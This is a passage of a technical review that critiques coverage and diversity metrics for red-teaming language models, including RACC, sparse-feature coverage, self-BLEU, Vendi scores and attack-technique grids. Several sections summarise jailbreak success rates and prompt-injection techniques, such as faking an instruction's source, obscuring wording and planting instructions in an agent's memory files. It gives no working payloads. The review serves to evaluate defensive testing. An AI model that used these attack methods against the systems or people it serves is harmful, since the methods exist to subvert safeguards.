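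| Change to the plain suite | SorryBench, RACC | SorryBench, neurons | ORBench, RACC | ORBench, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add ordinary harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Add paraphrases | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Add harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Add successful jailbreaks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |
| Substitute paraphrases | −7.00% | −0.60% | −8.34% | +6.73% |
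| Substitute harmless prompts | −4.90% | +16.76% | −9.57% | +30.35% |
| Substitute successful jailbreaks | +3.32% | +1.58% | +11.28% | +0.70% |

A team could raise its neuron score on SorryBench by more than a fifth by adding harmless general instructions that don't test safety, but this would hardly change its RACC average. If the team replaced harmful prompts with harmless ones, its neuron score would still rise, while its RACC score would correctly fall.

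However, the size of the contrast depends partly on how the neuron figure is calculated. The 21.56% is a plain average of five percentage changes on very different scales. Neuron coverage rose by only 0.56% because it started at 99%. The number of top-k patterns, which has no fixed maximum, rose by 41%. TensorFuzz coverage rose by an average of 30% across the three models, but only because it rose by 90% on Qwen. It didn't change on the other two.

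The harmless prompts were also easy to separate from the harmful ones. Alpaca instructions mostly concern subjects far from those in a safety benchmark, so they could all fall near the same few centroids. Any prompt, harmful or not, has a nearest centroid and two strongest directions, so even a suite made entirely of recipes would reach at least one cluster. Harmless prompts raised top-k feature coverage by 8.79% on ORBench. A harder test would add harmless prompts that resemble the attacks and cover the same subjects.

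Paraphrases added much less than new prompts did on SorryBench, but on ORBench they raised the RACC average by 6.74%, about 60% of the gain from new prompts. A team could therefore improve its score noticeably by rewording its tests. In another test, on a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, paraphrases added more than ordinary harmful prompts (2.61% against 1.40%). Vicuna itself generated the paraphrases for the main tests, and some may have changed the meaning enough to count as new prompts.

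### Do successful jailbreaks raise the score more?

On SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised the RACC average by 7.67%, compared with 5.82% for ordinary harmful prompts. The difference came from Llama 2 and Qwen, since the gains on Vicuna were nearly equal, at 7.63% and 7.62%.

Jailbreaks had a larger lead over ordinary prompts on ORBench, where they raised RACC's coverage by 17.89%, compared with 11.02% for ordinary prompts. They also raised the average for neuron criteria more than ordinary prompts did, by 12.89% compared with 7.90%. Both increases were about 1.6 times those from ordinary prompts, so RACC's relative sensitivity to jailbreaks was no greater than that of neuron criteria on this benchmark. Its advantage there is that it discounts harmless prompts and paraphrases.

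Wei and colleagues also tested sensitivity by varying one setting at a time. They write that jailbreaks "consistently and substantially" add more coverage than other prompts across the settings of the three criteria that use single directions. But their figures for Vicuna show the opposite for most criteria, even at the default settings.

| Criterion | SorryBench, ordinary | SorryBench, jailbreaks | ORBench, ordinary | ORBench, jailbreaks |
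|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | +3.24% | 0.00% | +4.89% | +0.74% |
| Top-k feature coverage | +6.65% | +4.30% | +4.65% | +6.55% |
| Feature intensity coverage | +4.44% | +0.86% | +5.19% | +1.07% |
| Semantic cluster coverage | +12.22% | +7.09% | +10.26% | +1.09% |
| Pairwise concept coverage | +9.80% | +1.60% | +11.58% | +3.23% |
| Cluster boundary coverage | +8.69% | +13.32% | +5.63% | +4.63% |

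Jailbreaks added less coverage than ordinary prompts on five of the six criteria for each benchmark. For cluster coverage on SorryBench, the plain suite reached about 25 of the 32 clusters. Ordinary prompts added about three more, and jailbreaks added fewer than two. On SorryBench, jailbreaks also didn't add more than ordinary prompts at any of the nine fixed threshold settings tested for the three single-direction criteria.

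Wei and colleagues also offer a way to choose the settings automatically from the calibration set. For example, the number of clusters is the square root of ten times the number of calibration prompts, rounded up. With 100 prompts this gives 32 clusters, the same as the default, so the cluster coverage result can't change. The automatic method raises the threshold for safety feature coverage on SorryBench, but the gain is still 29.24% with ordinary prompts and 3.57% with jailbreaks.

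An earlier version of the paper averaged the sensitivity results over all three models, and those averages mostly support the claim. With 32 clusters, for example, jailbreaks raised cluster coverage by 11.19%, compared with 6.83% for ordinary prompts. Vicuna may be an exception, possibly because it refuses less often, so the prompts it answers could resemble the benchmark as a whole.

Random variation between suites is another likely explanation. The paper reports the same default setup on Vicuna and SorryBench in three places, and the results differ:

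| Where the default setup appears | Ordinary prompts | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | +7.62% | +7.63% | 0.01 points |
| Test of calibration set size | +5.76% | +10.20% | 4.44 points |
| Test of the number of directions | +7.65% | +7.94% | 0.29 points |

The lead ranges from almost zero to more than four points. It averages 1.85 points over the three models in the main comparison, so a new draw of prompts could plausibly erase it. The effect of substituting paraphrases varies even more, from −9.33% to −25.50%. The researchers could test whether the lead is reliable by drawing perhaps 50 suites of each kind and reporting the spread of the differences.

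The result for layers is no more stable across versions. In the earlier version, ordinary prompts raised the RACC average on Vicuna by 31–36% at each of the four layers, while jailbreaks raised it by only 16–26%. In the current version, ordinary prompts raise it by less than 10% at each of those layers. The suites may have changed between versions, but a coverage score is hard to interpret if such a change can shrink its gains to a third of their earlier size.

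### What the directions respond to

To see what the directions represent, Wei and colleagues looked up the ORBench prompts with the largest projections on several of them. The top prompts on the first direction were about deception, those on the second about workplace harassment, those on the third about sexual content, and those on the fourth about weapons. Self-harm appeared on the ninth. The first direction grouped prompts from two of the benchmark's categories, so the method can find themes that the labels separate.

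This is good evidence that the directions are readable, but they mostly reflect subject matter. The two example prompts for the sexual content direction ask for explanations of sexual harassment and polyamory, and a student could ask either one. A harmless question about a sensitive subject can evidently have as large a projection as a harmful one.

Harmless prompts can also score highest. Wei and colleagues identified the single prompt that raises each criterion most on Vicuna. For pairwise coverage, it is a question about how to protect user data from hackers, which has large projections on 24 directions at once and so covers 276 of the 2,016 pairs, almost 14%. For boundary coverage, it is a question about solitary sexual activity, which lies 18.45 units from the nearest centroid. Neither asks for anything harmful, although both come from a set labelled toxic. A team using these criteria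 to choose its next test would pick such questions ahead of real attacks.

The leading prompts for two other criteria reveal little about safety either. The leading prompt for intensity coverage reaches 64 bins, one on each direction, but so does any prompt within the calibrated range. The leading prompt for top-k coverage has safety directions in both of its top places, as every prompt does if the ranking includes only those 64 directions.

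The directions can still be useful for measuring coverage. A score that follows subject matter can show, for example, that a suite has no prompts about self-harm. It is weaker evidence that the model will fail on a prompt, so the criteria are better suited to finding gaps than to ranking attacks by danger. Wei and colleagues also use the criteria to filter pools of prompts and select those likely to succeed, but those experiments test prediction and need separate treatment.

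### A reference set of 100 prompts

With 100 calibration prompts and 32 clusters, about three prompts define each centroid, far fewer than the 20 to 30 per group in the simulations of cluster analysis described earlier. Replacing one prompt could move its centroid by a third of the distance between the old prompt and the new one. The clusters probably also vary in size. In the case study, one cluster has 20 members, 17 of them about harassment. If those members are calibration prompts, the other 31 clusters contain only 80 prompts in total.

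Averaging 20 prompts per cluster would require a calibration set of 640 prompts, which is more than SorryBench contains, so the analyst would have to pool benchmarks or use about five clusters.

Wei and colleagues tested smaller sets and found that performance improved with more prompts. With ten prompts, jailbreaks raised the RACC average by 0.73% and ordinary prompts raised it by 1.71%. Jailbreaks raised it more than ordinary prompts did with 20 prompts (4.56% against 3.70%) and with 50 (8.31% against 6.04%). They conclude that even 20 prompts can give reasonable results. But 20 prompts can yield at most 19 directions and 20 clusters, so the score in that test can't have had the same denominators as the default score. Another test uses 128 directions, which is more than 100 prompts can yield at a single layer. Reports of RACC scores should therefore state how many directions and clusters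 the analyst obtained, not just how many they requested.

The coverage score also depends on which calibration prompts the analyst chooses, and these tests don't measure that effect. If the analyst favours prompts that already get past the model's refusals, kinds of attack that the model has so far refused may contribute few or no directions or clusters. A suite could then score well while neglecting categories where nobody has yet found a working attack. SorryBench has 44 categories, so even an evenly spread set of 100 prompts would average just over two per category. Drawing calibration prompts evenly from the categories, whether or not the prompts succeed, would give a fairer denominator for the coverage score.

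The thresholds also make scores hard to compare between models. With the default settings and SorryBench's plain suite, safety feature coverage was 53% on Vicuna, 49% on Llama 2 and 99% on Qwen. Pairwise coverage was 45%, 48% and 100%, respectively. The higher scores on Qwen don't show that the suite tested it twice as thoroughly, because a fixed threshold may be much easier to reach on one model than on another, as with sparse features. Both scores also had almost no room to rise on Qwen, so changes to the suite could barely affect them.

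An analyst can reduce this problem by setting each threshold at a percentile of the calibration projections, as the automatic version of RACC does. At the 90th percentile, safety feature coverage for Vicuna's plain suite falls from 52% to 23%. The lower score leaves more room for improvement, but the drop confirms that the absolute figure depends heavily on the threshold. Comparing two suites on the same model and calibration set is safer than reading either score as the share of possible attacks that a team has tried.

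## Scoring coverage with sparse features

An analyst who finds an untested direction or cluster still has to work out what it represents. Feature Activation Coverage (FAC), a score from *Less is Enough*, counts sparse features instead, so each gap comes with a description that a language model can use to write new examples. The paper's most detailed test measures whether filling the gaps in a training dataset produces a better toxicity classifier.

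### How the score works

FAC's reference set, called an anchor dataset, is a large collection of examples relevant to the task. For toxicity detection, the researchers used 8,637 examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data for training helpful and harmless chatbots. The attacks in HH-RLHF come from the collection that Ganguli and colleagues mapped, so FAC can't reveal that the collection lacks attacks on coding ability.

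Each example goes through Llama 3.1 8B, and a sparse autoencoder turns the activations at layer 16 into values for 65,536 features. A feature counts as active in an example if its value is above a threshold δ at any token after the opening template.

Most features have nothing to do with toxicity, so GPT-4o mini selects the relevant ones. For each feature, it summarises the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly, then rates whether the feature indicates toxic intent as "yes", "probably", "maybe" or "no". A written guideline lists what counts as toxic, including crimes, requests for private information and self-harm. Only features rated "maybe" or higher are kept. This kept a feature about robbery and burglary and removed one that fires on the word "According".

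The score is then

FAC = (relevant features active in at least one test example) / (relevant features active in at least one anchor example)

The missing features are those that the anchor dataset activates and the test suite doesn't. Suppose the anchor dataset activates ten relevant features, all with values above 2, and the threshold is 1.

| Sparse feature | Highest value in the test suite | Active? |
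|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 3.1 | Yes |
| Theft | 2.4 | Yes |
| Hacking | 2.2 | Yes |
| Weapons | 1.8 | Yes |
| Private information | 1.5 | Yes |
| Exam cheating | 1.2 | Yes |
| Threats | 0.6 | No |
| Self-harm | 0.3 | No |
| Drugs | 0 | No |
| Defamation | 0 | No |

The suite activates six of the ten features, so FAC is 60%, and the bottom four are missing. At a threshold of 0, threats and self-harm would also count as activated, and FAC would be 80%. At a threshold of 2, FAC would be 30%.

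The printed formula has a small flaw, because its numerator includes relevant features that the anchor dataset does not activate. If the suite also activated two of those, FAC would rise to 80% even though the same four features would still be missing. The numerator should include only relevant features that the anchor dataset activates.

GPT-4o mini's ratings determine FAC's denominator. Two human annotators judged 84% of a sample of the selected features relevant, but didn't check the rejected features. For red teaming, the guideline is a bigger problem than the ratings. Under its rules, role-play, translation and encoding aren't signs of toxic intent, so features for these attack techniques would probably be excluded. FAC would then measure which harmful subjects a suite covers, and a team interested in techniques would need a different guideline.

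Long prompts can also score higher. The autoencoder keeps 20 features per token, so a prompt of 100 tokens can activate up to 2,000 features, compared with at most 200 for a prompt of ten tokens. A team could raise its score by padding its prompts, especially at a low threshold.

### Writing examples for the missing features

For toxicity detection, the list of missing features had 214 entries. GPT-4o mini rated 65 of them "yes", 38 "probably" and 111 "maybe", so more than half were only possibly relevant. The same procedure gave about 300 features for a Qwen model and 1,600 for a Mistral model. FAC scores from different models therefore have very different denominators, so comparing them would be a mistake.

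A language model, by default Llama 3.1 8B itself, then writes examples for each missing feature in two steps. In the first step, it writes a few candidates from the feature's description. The researchers measure the feature's value in each candidate and keep one with a high value and one with a low value. For the defamation feature above, the candidates might have values of 2.6, 0.9 and 0, and the pair would be those with 2.6 and 0.

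In the second step, the researchers give the language model this pair as a demonstration, and it generates more candidates. They discard any in which the feature's value isn't above the threshold and keep those with the highest values. This produced 200 examples for toxicity detection.

With the demonstration pair, the new examples activated 175 of the 214 missing features, compared with 149 when the model worked from the description alone. The paper reports these results as FAC scores of 81.8% and 69.6%, so it divided by the 214 missing features, although the formula divides by every relevant feature in the anchor dataset. The scores depend heavily on the threshold, and at a threshold of 4 they are 18.2% and 9.4%.

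The numbers are also inconsistent. If the 200 examples each target a different feature and each passed the filter, they should activate at least 200 of the missing features, not 175.

The filter checks only that the feature is active. Every new example automatically gets the label "toxic", although a harmless question about defamation could also activate the defamation feature. A red team using this procedure would need to check separately that each new prompt is an attack.

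### Results for toxicity detection

The researchers used the examples to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B to classify user queries as toxic or not. They tested it on ToxicChat, a dataset of 10,165 real user queries, about 7% of them toxic.

They scored each classifier by the area under its precision–recall curve, also called average precision. Precision is the share of flagged queries that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic queries that the classifier flags. A classifier that ranks every toxic query above every harmless one scores 100%, while random ranking scores about 7% on this dataset.

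The table compares FAC with the full human-written dataset and two other methods of generating examples. SynAlign is designed to match the distribution of real data, and Prismatic Synthesis uses the model's gradients to find underrepresented regions. All the synthetic datasets were the same size. The researchers trained the classifier either with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices throughout the model, or by changing only the final classification layer.

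| Training data | Average precision, LoRA | Average precision, final layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.97% | 38.97% |
| Full human dataset | 49.59% | 44.31% |
| Prismatic Synthesis | 52.11% | 45.43% |
| SynAlign | 58.83% | 42.68% |
| FAC | 62.60% | 49.12% |

FAC scores highest in both columns, almost four points above the next-best method each time. It beats the human dataset by 13 points with LoRA but by less than five when only the final layer is trained. The baseline is the same in both columns, so the often-quoted gain of 23.6 points over it may partly reflect the training method.

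The results depend heavily on the training method. When the researchers retrained all 7.5 billion parameters on the FAC examples, average precision was 29%, well below the baseline. They attribute this to overfitting, since there were only about 200 toxic examples. SynAlign fell from second place to below the human dataset, which is another reason not to read much into the ranking of the rivals.

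### Filling 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the gaps

The better evidence that coverage itself helps comes from runs that used the same method on different shares of the missing features, training only the final layer. With one example per feature, average precision rose from 45.60% when the examples targeted 30% of the missing features to 46.62% at 60% and 49.12% at 100%. The 90% run scored between the 60% and 100% runs.

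The 30% run had only 61 examples, so the researchers repeated it with 200 examples spread over the same features. This raised average precision by just half a point. With 200 examples in both cases, going from 30% to 100% of the features therefore raised it by about three points. Using five examples for every feature instead of one raised it by only 0.8 points.

This is a fair experiment, and it supports the claim that training data covering more relevant features is better than data repeating the same ones. The effect is modest, though. When GPT-4o mini wrote the examples instead of Llama, average precision fell by 4.2 points, more than the gain from raising coverage.

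In a second round, the researchers found 113 features still missing after the first and had the newly trained model write examples for them. Those examples activated 72 of the 113 features, and average precision rose from 61.1% to 64.2%.

### A correlation with about eight points

FAC and average precision have a correlation of 0.95 across datasets. According to the project page for *Less is Enough*, the comparison is between methods of generating data. The results table lists eight methods, including FAC's own, so the correlation appears to be computed from eight points, or ten if it also includes the baseline and the human dataset.

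With eight points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.95 runs from about 0.74 to 0.99. That still suggests a strong relationship, but one of the points is the method built to maximise FAC, which has both the highest coverage (81.8%) and the highest average precision. Its coverage is high almost by definition, because the filter selects examples using the same features that the score counts. Its high average precision is a real finding, but a single point at the end of the range can account for much of a correlation, so the result would be more convincing if it held without FAC's own dataset. On the paper's other tasks, such as predicting which of two responses people prefer, the correlations range from 0.72 to 0.88.

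An appendix compares how FAC and other diversity measures correlate with average precision on the toxicity task. The reported correlation is 0.93 for FAC, −0.58 for Distinct-1 (the share of words in a dataset that are distinct), and −0.66 for the equivalent measure on pairs of grammatical categories. Measures of how widely text embeddings spread had weak and inconsistent correlations.

These correlations do not show that variety in wording makes training data worse. With eight points, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of them is. The comparison also favors FAC, because GPT-4o mini had already restricted it to features relevant to toxicity, while the other measures used no information about the task and counted variety of every kind.

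### Sparse features or dense clusters?

The same gap-filling procedure could work with clusters, so the researchers tested whether sparse features were necessary. They ran k-means on the model's raw activations (the paper calls them dense embeddings), found underrepresented clusters, and generated the same number of examples for them.

| How the method chose what to generate | Average precision |
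|---|---|
| Underrepresented clusters of raw activations | 45.57% |
| Random sparse features | 50.61% |
| Missing relevant sparse features | 62.60% |

They conclude that sparse features are a better basis for generating data than clusters, and that FAC picks the right ones. The first conclusion is plausible, since even random sparse features beat the clusters by five points. A description of one feature probably gives a language model clearer instructions than a cluster of mixed examples. But the clusters also did worse than several ordinary methods, including the simple Alpaca method at 50.59%, so the experiment may have tested a weak version of the cluster approach.

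The 12-point gap between the lower two rows has two possible causes. The FAC examples targeted features that were relevant to toxicity and missing from the existing data, while the random features were not chosen for either property. If relevance accounts for most of the gain, checking for missing features adds little. A fairer control would choose at random from all the relevant features, whether or not the data already covered them. The clusters should go through the same relevance check.

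The paper's theoretical argument for sparse features is weaker than the experiment. The paper links each sparse feature to the cluster where it is most often active, and treats the feature as covered if the new data reach that cluster. If theft and exam cheating share a cluster and the suite covers only theft, the cluster method counts both as covered, which the paper treats as an error. Sparse features avoid this error only because the paper defines coverage as the activation of sparse features. If it had defined coverage by clusters, the clusters would have been exact and the sparse features would have made the errors, so the argument doesn't show which representation is better at finding failures.

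The exact way the score counts features also matters little. Recording only whether each feature was active gave 62.60%, weighting it by how often it was active gave 61.74%, and weighting it by how strongly it was active gave 63.01%.

### From training data to red teaming

Classifiers performed better when their training data covered more of the relevant features, and the runs with fixed numbers of examples suggest that coverage was part of the cause. The results don't show that a red team would find new failures by writing prompts for missing features.

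A gap in training data can directly weaken a classifier, because it wasn't trained on examples of that kind, but the target model is unaffected by a gap in the test suite and may already refuse every request in the untested region.

Some failures may also not correspond to any single feature. The method improved results on math and programming benchmarks by at most 1.5 points. The researchers suggest that multi-step skills depend on several layers at once, while the autoencoder covers only one. Multi-step attacks could be equally hard to capture.

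A direct test would start with a target model and a suite that a red team has already run. The team would list the suite's missing features and have a language model write 200 attack prompts for them. As a control, the same language model would write 200 prompts for relevant features that the suite already covers, with the same two steps and filter. The target model would respond to each prompt the same number of times, and a judge who doesn't know which group a prompt belongs to would mark which attacks succeeded. The team would compare the number of novel failures in the two groups.

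The rule for counting novel failures can't refer to sparse features. If a failure counted as novel simply because it involved a missing feature, prompts aimed at the gaps would find more novel failures by definition. The same-fix rule avoids this by checking whether a patch made for the old failures also stops the new attack. The test also needs enough prompts to detect a difference between the groups. If 20% of the gap prompts and 10% of the control prompts revealed novel failures, 200 prompts per group would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the prompts were independent. If the rates were 4% and 2%, the same chance would require more than 1,100 prompts per group.

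## Comparing coverage scores with other diversity measures

Many papers on automated red teaming measure diversity by comparing the prompts in a suite with one another, which avoids the need to choose a reference set. A diversity score is easier to compute than a coverage score, but it can't identify a kind of attack that the suite lacks because it uses only the prompts in the suite.

### Comparing words

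An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The simplest measure is the share of a suite's n-grams that are different:

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

The requests "describe the lock" and "describe the alarm" contain six words, four of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.67. Three of their four 2-grams are different, so distinct-2 is 0.75. Adding a third prompt made of three different nonsense words would raise distinct-1 to 7/9, or 0.78. The score also tends to fall as a suite gets larger or its prompts get longer, because common words such as "the" keep recurring.

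Self-BLEU measures overlap instead. BLEU, a score from machine translation, depends on the share of a text's n-grams that also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the suite as the references for each prompt:

self-BLEU = (1/N) Σᵢ BLEU(xᵢ, all other prompts)

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) explains that self-BLEU is 1 for identical texts and 0 for completely different ones, so a lower score means more variety. If BLEU counts only single words, the two example requests have a self-BLEU of 0.67, because each shares two of its three words with the other. Random wording also lowers the score. The same paper found that sampling at high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, often produced strings that don't belong to any natural language. A larger suite raises the score, because each added prompt is another reference to match.

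Papers also compute self-BLEU in different ways, so their scores aren't comparable. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a red-teaming study, uses single words to stay consistent with earlier work, while *Intent Factored Generation* splits text with a language model's own tokenizer. *VERA-V* (2025), which attacks models that read both images and text, reports a self-BLEU of about 0.44 and takes this as confirmation that its attacks span "multiple modes rather than collapsing". However, attacks that all use one strategy could get the same score if their wording varied.

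### Comparing embeddings

Embedding measures compare meanings instead of words. The mean pairwise distance is

d = average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of prompts

where eᵢ is the text embedding of prompt i. The Vendi score starts from the same similarities, arranged in a matrix K with Kᵢⱼ = cos(eᵢ, eⱼ). If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of K/N, the score is the exponential of their entropy:

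Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The eigenvalues add up to 1 and describe how the suite divides among independent directions in the embedding space. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) interprets the resulting score as the effective number of distinct texts. It ranges from 1 when all N prompts are identical to N when they are all unrelated.

Suppose a suite has four prompts in two duplicate pairs, and the pairs are unrelated. Two of the six possible pairings have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1, so the mean distance is 0.67. The eigenvalues of the normalized similarity matrix are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, so the Vendi score is 2.0. A second suite has three duplicates and one unrelated prompt. Its mean distance is 0.5, its nonzero eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, and its Vendi score is about 1.75.

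Both measures reasonably rank the more balanced suite higher. But neither shows which region is missing, and the second suite would score the same if its outlier were a harmless request for a cake recipe. If each suite reached two of ten reference clusters, both would have 20% coverage. That score would not reflect the difference in balance, but the analyst could list the eight clusters each suite missed.

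The Vendi score is easier to interpret than the mean distance. If 100 prompts form two equal and unrelated groups, the mean distance is 0.51. With ten such groups it is 0.91, and with 100 unrelated prompts it is 1. The Vendi score equals the number of groups in each case: 2, 10 and 100. But the Vendi score of a varied suite keeps growing as the team adds prompts, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size. Differences in length and format can inflate both measures because they also affect the embeddings.

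### Spread across categories

If every prompt has a category label, the analyst can measure how evenly the suite is spread. With K categories and a share pₖ of the prompts in category k,

normalised entropy = (−Σ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln K

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ²

share of filled cells = (categories with at least one prompt) / K

The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two randomly drawn prompts belong to different categories. *ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system for AI agents, reports it alongside normalised entropy. A few stray hits on rare categories raise the index only slightly. Normalised entropy is lower when an attacker spreads its attacks evenly over only some categories than when it spreads them evenly over all.

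The table shows these measures for suites A and B from the first section, which had ten clusters and 100 prompts each. Suite C is new and has 91 prompts in one cluster and one in each of the other nine.

| Measure | Suite A | Suite B | Suite C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Share of filled cells | 20% | 80% | 100% |

Suite C fills every cluster but has the worst balance, so it makes sense to report a measure of balance alongside the share of clusters filled. The entropy calculation has to include empty clusters in K. If the analyst counted only the two clusters that suite A uses, suite A's normalised entropy would be 0.97.

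### Words, intents and tactics

*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured three kinds of diversity separately. It compared six existing datasets with TRIDENT-Core, a set of 26,311 harmful requests written by a language model playing many personas. Three of the seven datasets had the same self-BLEU of 0.04 but were spread quite differently over 100 categories of malicious intent.

| Dataset | Self-BLEU | Intent entropy | Equivalent number of equally common intents |
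|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.04 | 5.51 | 46 |
| WildChat | 0.04 | 5.56 | 47 |
| TRIDENT-Core | 0.04 | 6.21 | 74 |

The last column is 2 raised to the entropy. The entropies must be in bits, because with natural logarithms the entropy over 100 categories can't exceed 4.6. The 100 categories somewhat favor TRIDENT-Core, since they subdivide the 14 domains that guided its generation. But it also had the most even spread under two classifications from other research groups.

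To assess the diversity of tactics, Wu and colleagues measured how often each of ten tactics appeared in TRIDENT-Edge, a version of the dataset that adds six jailbreak methods. They found that its diversity was comparable to that of WildBreak, a dataset designed to combine jailbreak tactics. Four of the tactics were more common in TRIDENT-Edge and the other six in WildBreak.

To test whether diversity improves safety, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 prompts from each dataset, paired with safe answers, and then attacked it with seven benchmarks. The average attack success rate was 38% before training, 10% after training on WildBreak and 7% after training on TRIDENT-Edge. However, TRIDENT-Edge alone had the lowest rate on only three benchmarks. One of these consisted of its own prompts, and the researchers had rewritten the other two with jailbreak methods also used to build the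 dataset. TRIDENT-Edge tied for the lowest rate on one of the remaining four benchmarks and narrowly missed it on the other three.

Their ablations vary one kind of diversity at a time:

- **Words.** Training on prompts rewritten in simpler vocabulary, or on the prompts with the highest self-BLEU, left an average attack success rate of 19%. An ordinary sample from TRIDENT-Core brought it down to 12%. Selecting prompts that share many words probably also narrows the range of intents, so the effect may not come from wording alone.
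- **Intents.** A model trained on two of the 14 domains resisted attacks in those domains somewhat better than a model trained on all 14, but did worse in the others.
- **Tactics.** Training only on requests rewritten in the past tense didn't help against AdvBench prompts recast with personas. They succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 44% before any training. After training on the mixture of methods, which included personas, they succeeded 9% of the time.

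The last two results are good evidence that a gap in training data leaves the model weak in the same area. Like Feature Activation Coverage, they concern training data, not test suites.

Wu and colleagues also tested variety in the attacks themselves. Against Llama 3 8B, TRIDENT-Edge succeeded 81% of the time, while each jailbreak method alone succeeded 27–42% of the time. They attribute the higher rate to the mixture of tactics. But a rewritten prompt entered TRIDENT-Edge only if it had got past Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model, and this selection could explain much of the difference.

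### Measuring attack strategy

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue that word and embedding measures can miss variation in attack strategy, because two prompts can differ greatly in wording or embedding and still be the same kind of attack. They instead count the filled cells in a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, and use the same grid to guide their search. They acknowledge that a different list of styles would change the cells and the scores.

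Research on prompt injection supports the criticism. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as an email or web page. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents PIAtlas, a taxonomy that classifies injections by how their text is constructed, regardless of their goal. It groups 34 techniques into six classes: manipulating the instruction itself, faking its source, obscuring its wording, applying social pressure, inventing a scenario and dictating the form of the response.

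Clustering the embeddings of 4,663 attack templates from existing benchmarks only partly recovered the techniques. Instructing the embedding model to represent how a template is constructed instead of its content raised the adjusted Rand index between clusters and technique labels from 0.14 to 0.39. Even then, each benchmark's wording still affected the clusters. Templates from different benchmarks that used identical techniques shared a cluster in only 0.3% of pairs, compared with 15% of random pairs.

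Damianakis and Psounis propose measuring coverage by the number of construction classes a red team has tried instead of the number of prompts. They count a class if at least 5% of the templates use it. Agent Security Bench contributes 2,000 templates to their data but uses only two of the six classes, while a set of 20 templates from an early paper on prompt injection uses all six. Attackers also use classes that are rare in benchmarks. Obscured wording appears in 5% of the benchmark templates but in 69% of a sample from a competition where people attacked a defended email assistant.

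The paper calls the proposal "a design implication, not a demonstrated speed-up" and says that testing it would require comparing searches guided by the classes with searches that are not. The six classes are also a coarse measure, because a suite can reach all of them and still leave most of the 34 techniques untried.

### Counting filled cells

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer grid, which pairs nine risk categories with twelve attack strategies for 108 pairings, to test agents that keep memory and configuration files between tasks. Some attacks try to plant malicious instructions in the agent's files, and others test whether instructions already there cause harm. Within the first 500 successes, the planting attacks covered more than 65 pairings and the others more than 95. The resulting benchmark of 330 cases covers 100 pairings, or 93%.

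That percentage depends on leaving out two dimensions that the system also varies, the type of attack (planting or exploiting) and which of five kinds of file the attack involves. Including them would give 1,080 cells. Since 300 of the 330 cases involve these files, the benchmark could fill at most 28% of the larger grid.

Labels can also inflate the count. AutoRedClaw's generator is told which pairings to produce, but a language model doesn't always write the kind of attack it was asked for. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) checked this for an automated attacker that tries every PIAtlas technique in turn. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the successful injections without seeing the intended technique, and found that technique in only 78% of them.

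They then compared AutoPI with three other attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks for agents. PIMiner draws on a library of strategies, Climbing the Hill trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo uses a language model to refine its attacks. The table also includes one starting template by itself and a version of AutoPI that only rewrites that template. Each row is based on 98 successful attacks, and the embeddings leave out the attacker's goal.

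| Attacker | Techniques (of 34) | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, all techniques | 22.9 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 0.45 | 9.7 |
| AutoDojo | 18.9 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 16.5 | 0.32 | 5.9 |
| AutoPI, one template rewritten | 14.9 | 0.41 | 8.0 |
| Fixed template | 5.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

AutoDojo ranks third by techniques but has the lowest Vendi score of the adaptive attackers. The embedding results depend on the encoder. With a different one, PIMiner had the highest Vendi score, 13.9, and the full version of AutoPI was no longer clearly ahead of Climbing the Hill or AutoPI's one-template version.

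Combining several techniques in one prompt also inflates the cell count. The fixed template in the last row is a single text used 98 times, but it fills five cells because it combines five techniques. On a smaller benchmark, with eight successes per attacker, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI 8.8, largely because PIMiner's injections averaged 5.2 technique labels each and AutoPI's averaged 1.6. A team that combines techniques in every prompt can fill cells quickly, but it won't learn which ones made the attack work.

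Damianakis and Psounis count a technique only if an attack using it succeeds, so their score also depends on how well the target resists. Across all its successful attacks, AutoPI covered 31 techniques against the open model Qwen3.6-35B but only nine against Claude Haiku 5.5, where it succeeded in six of 97 scenarios. It worked from the same list of techniques on both models. A report should therefore give two counts, one for the cells the team tried and one for the cells where an attack succeeded.

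The study is also a partial test of counting by construction. With the same limit of 529 attempts per scenario, trying all the techniques in the taxonomy found more kinds of working attack than rewriting one template (31 techniques versus 20) but broke fewer scenarios (43% versus 67%).

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | What to hold constant in comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Does the suite repeat the same wording? | Distinct n-grams or self-BLEU | Number and length of prompts; n-gram size |
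| How different are two typical prompts? | Mean pairwise distance | Embedding model; prompt format |
| How many unrelated prompts is the suite worth? | Vendi score | Embedding model; number of prompts |
| Is the suite balanced across known categories? | Normalised entropy or Gini–Simpson index | List of categories |
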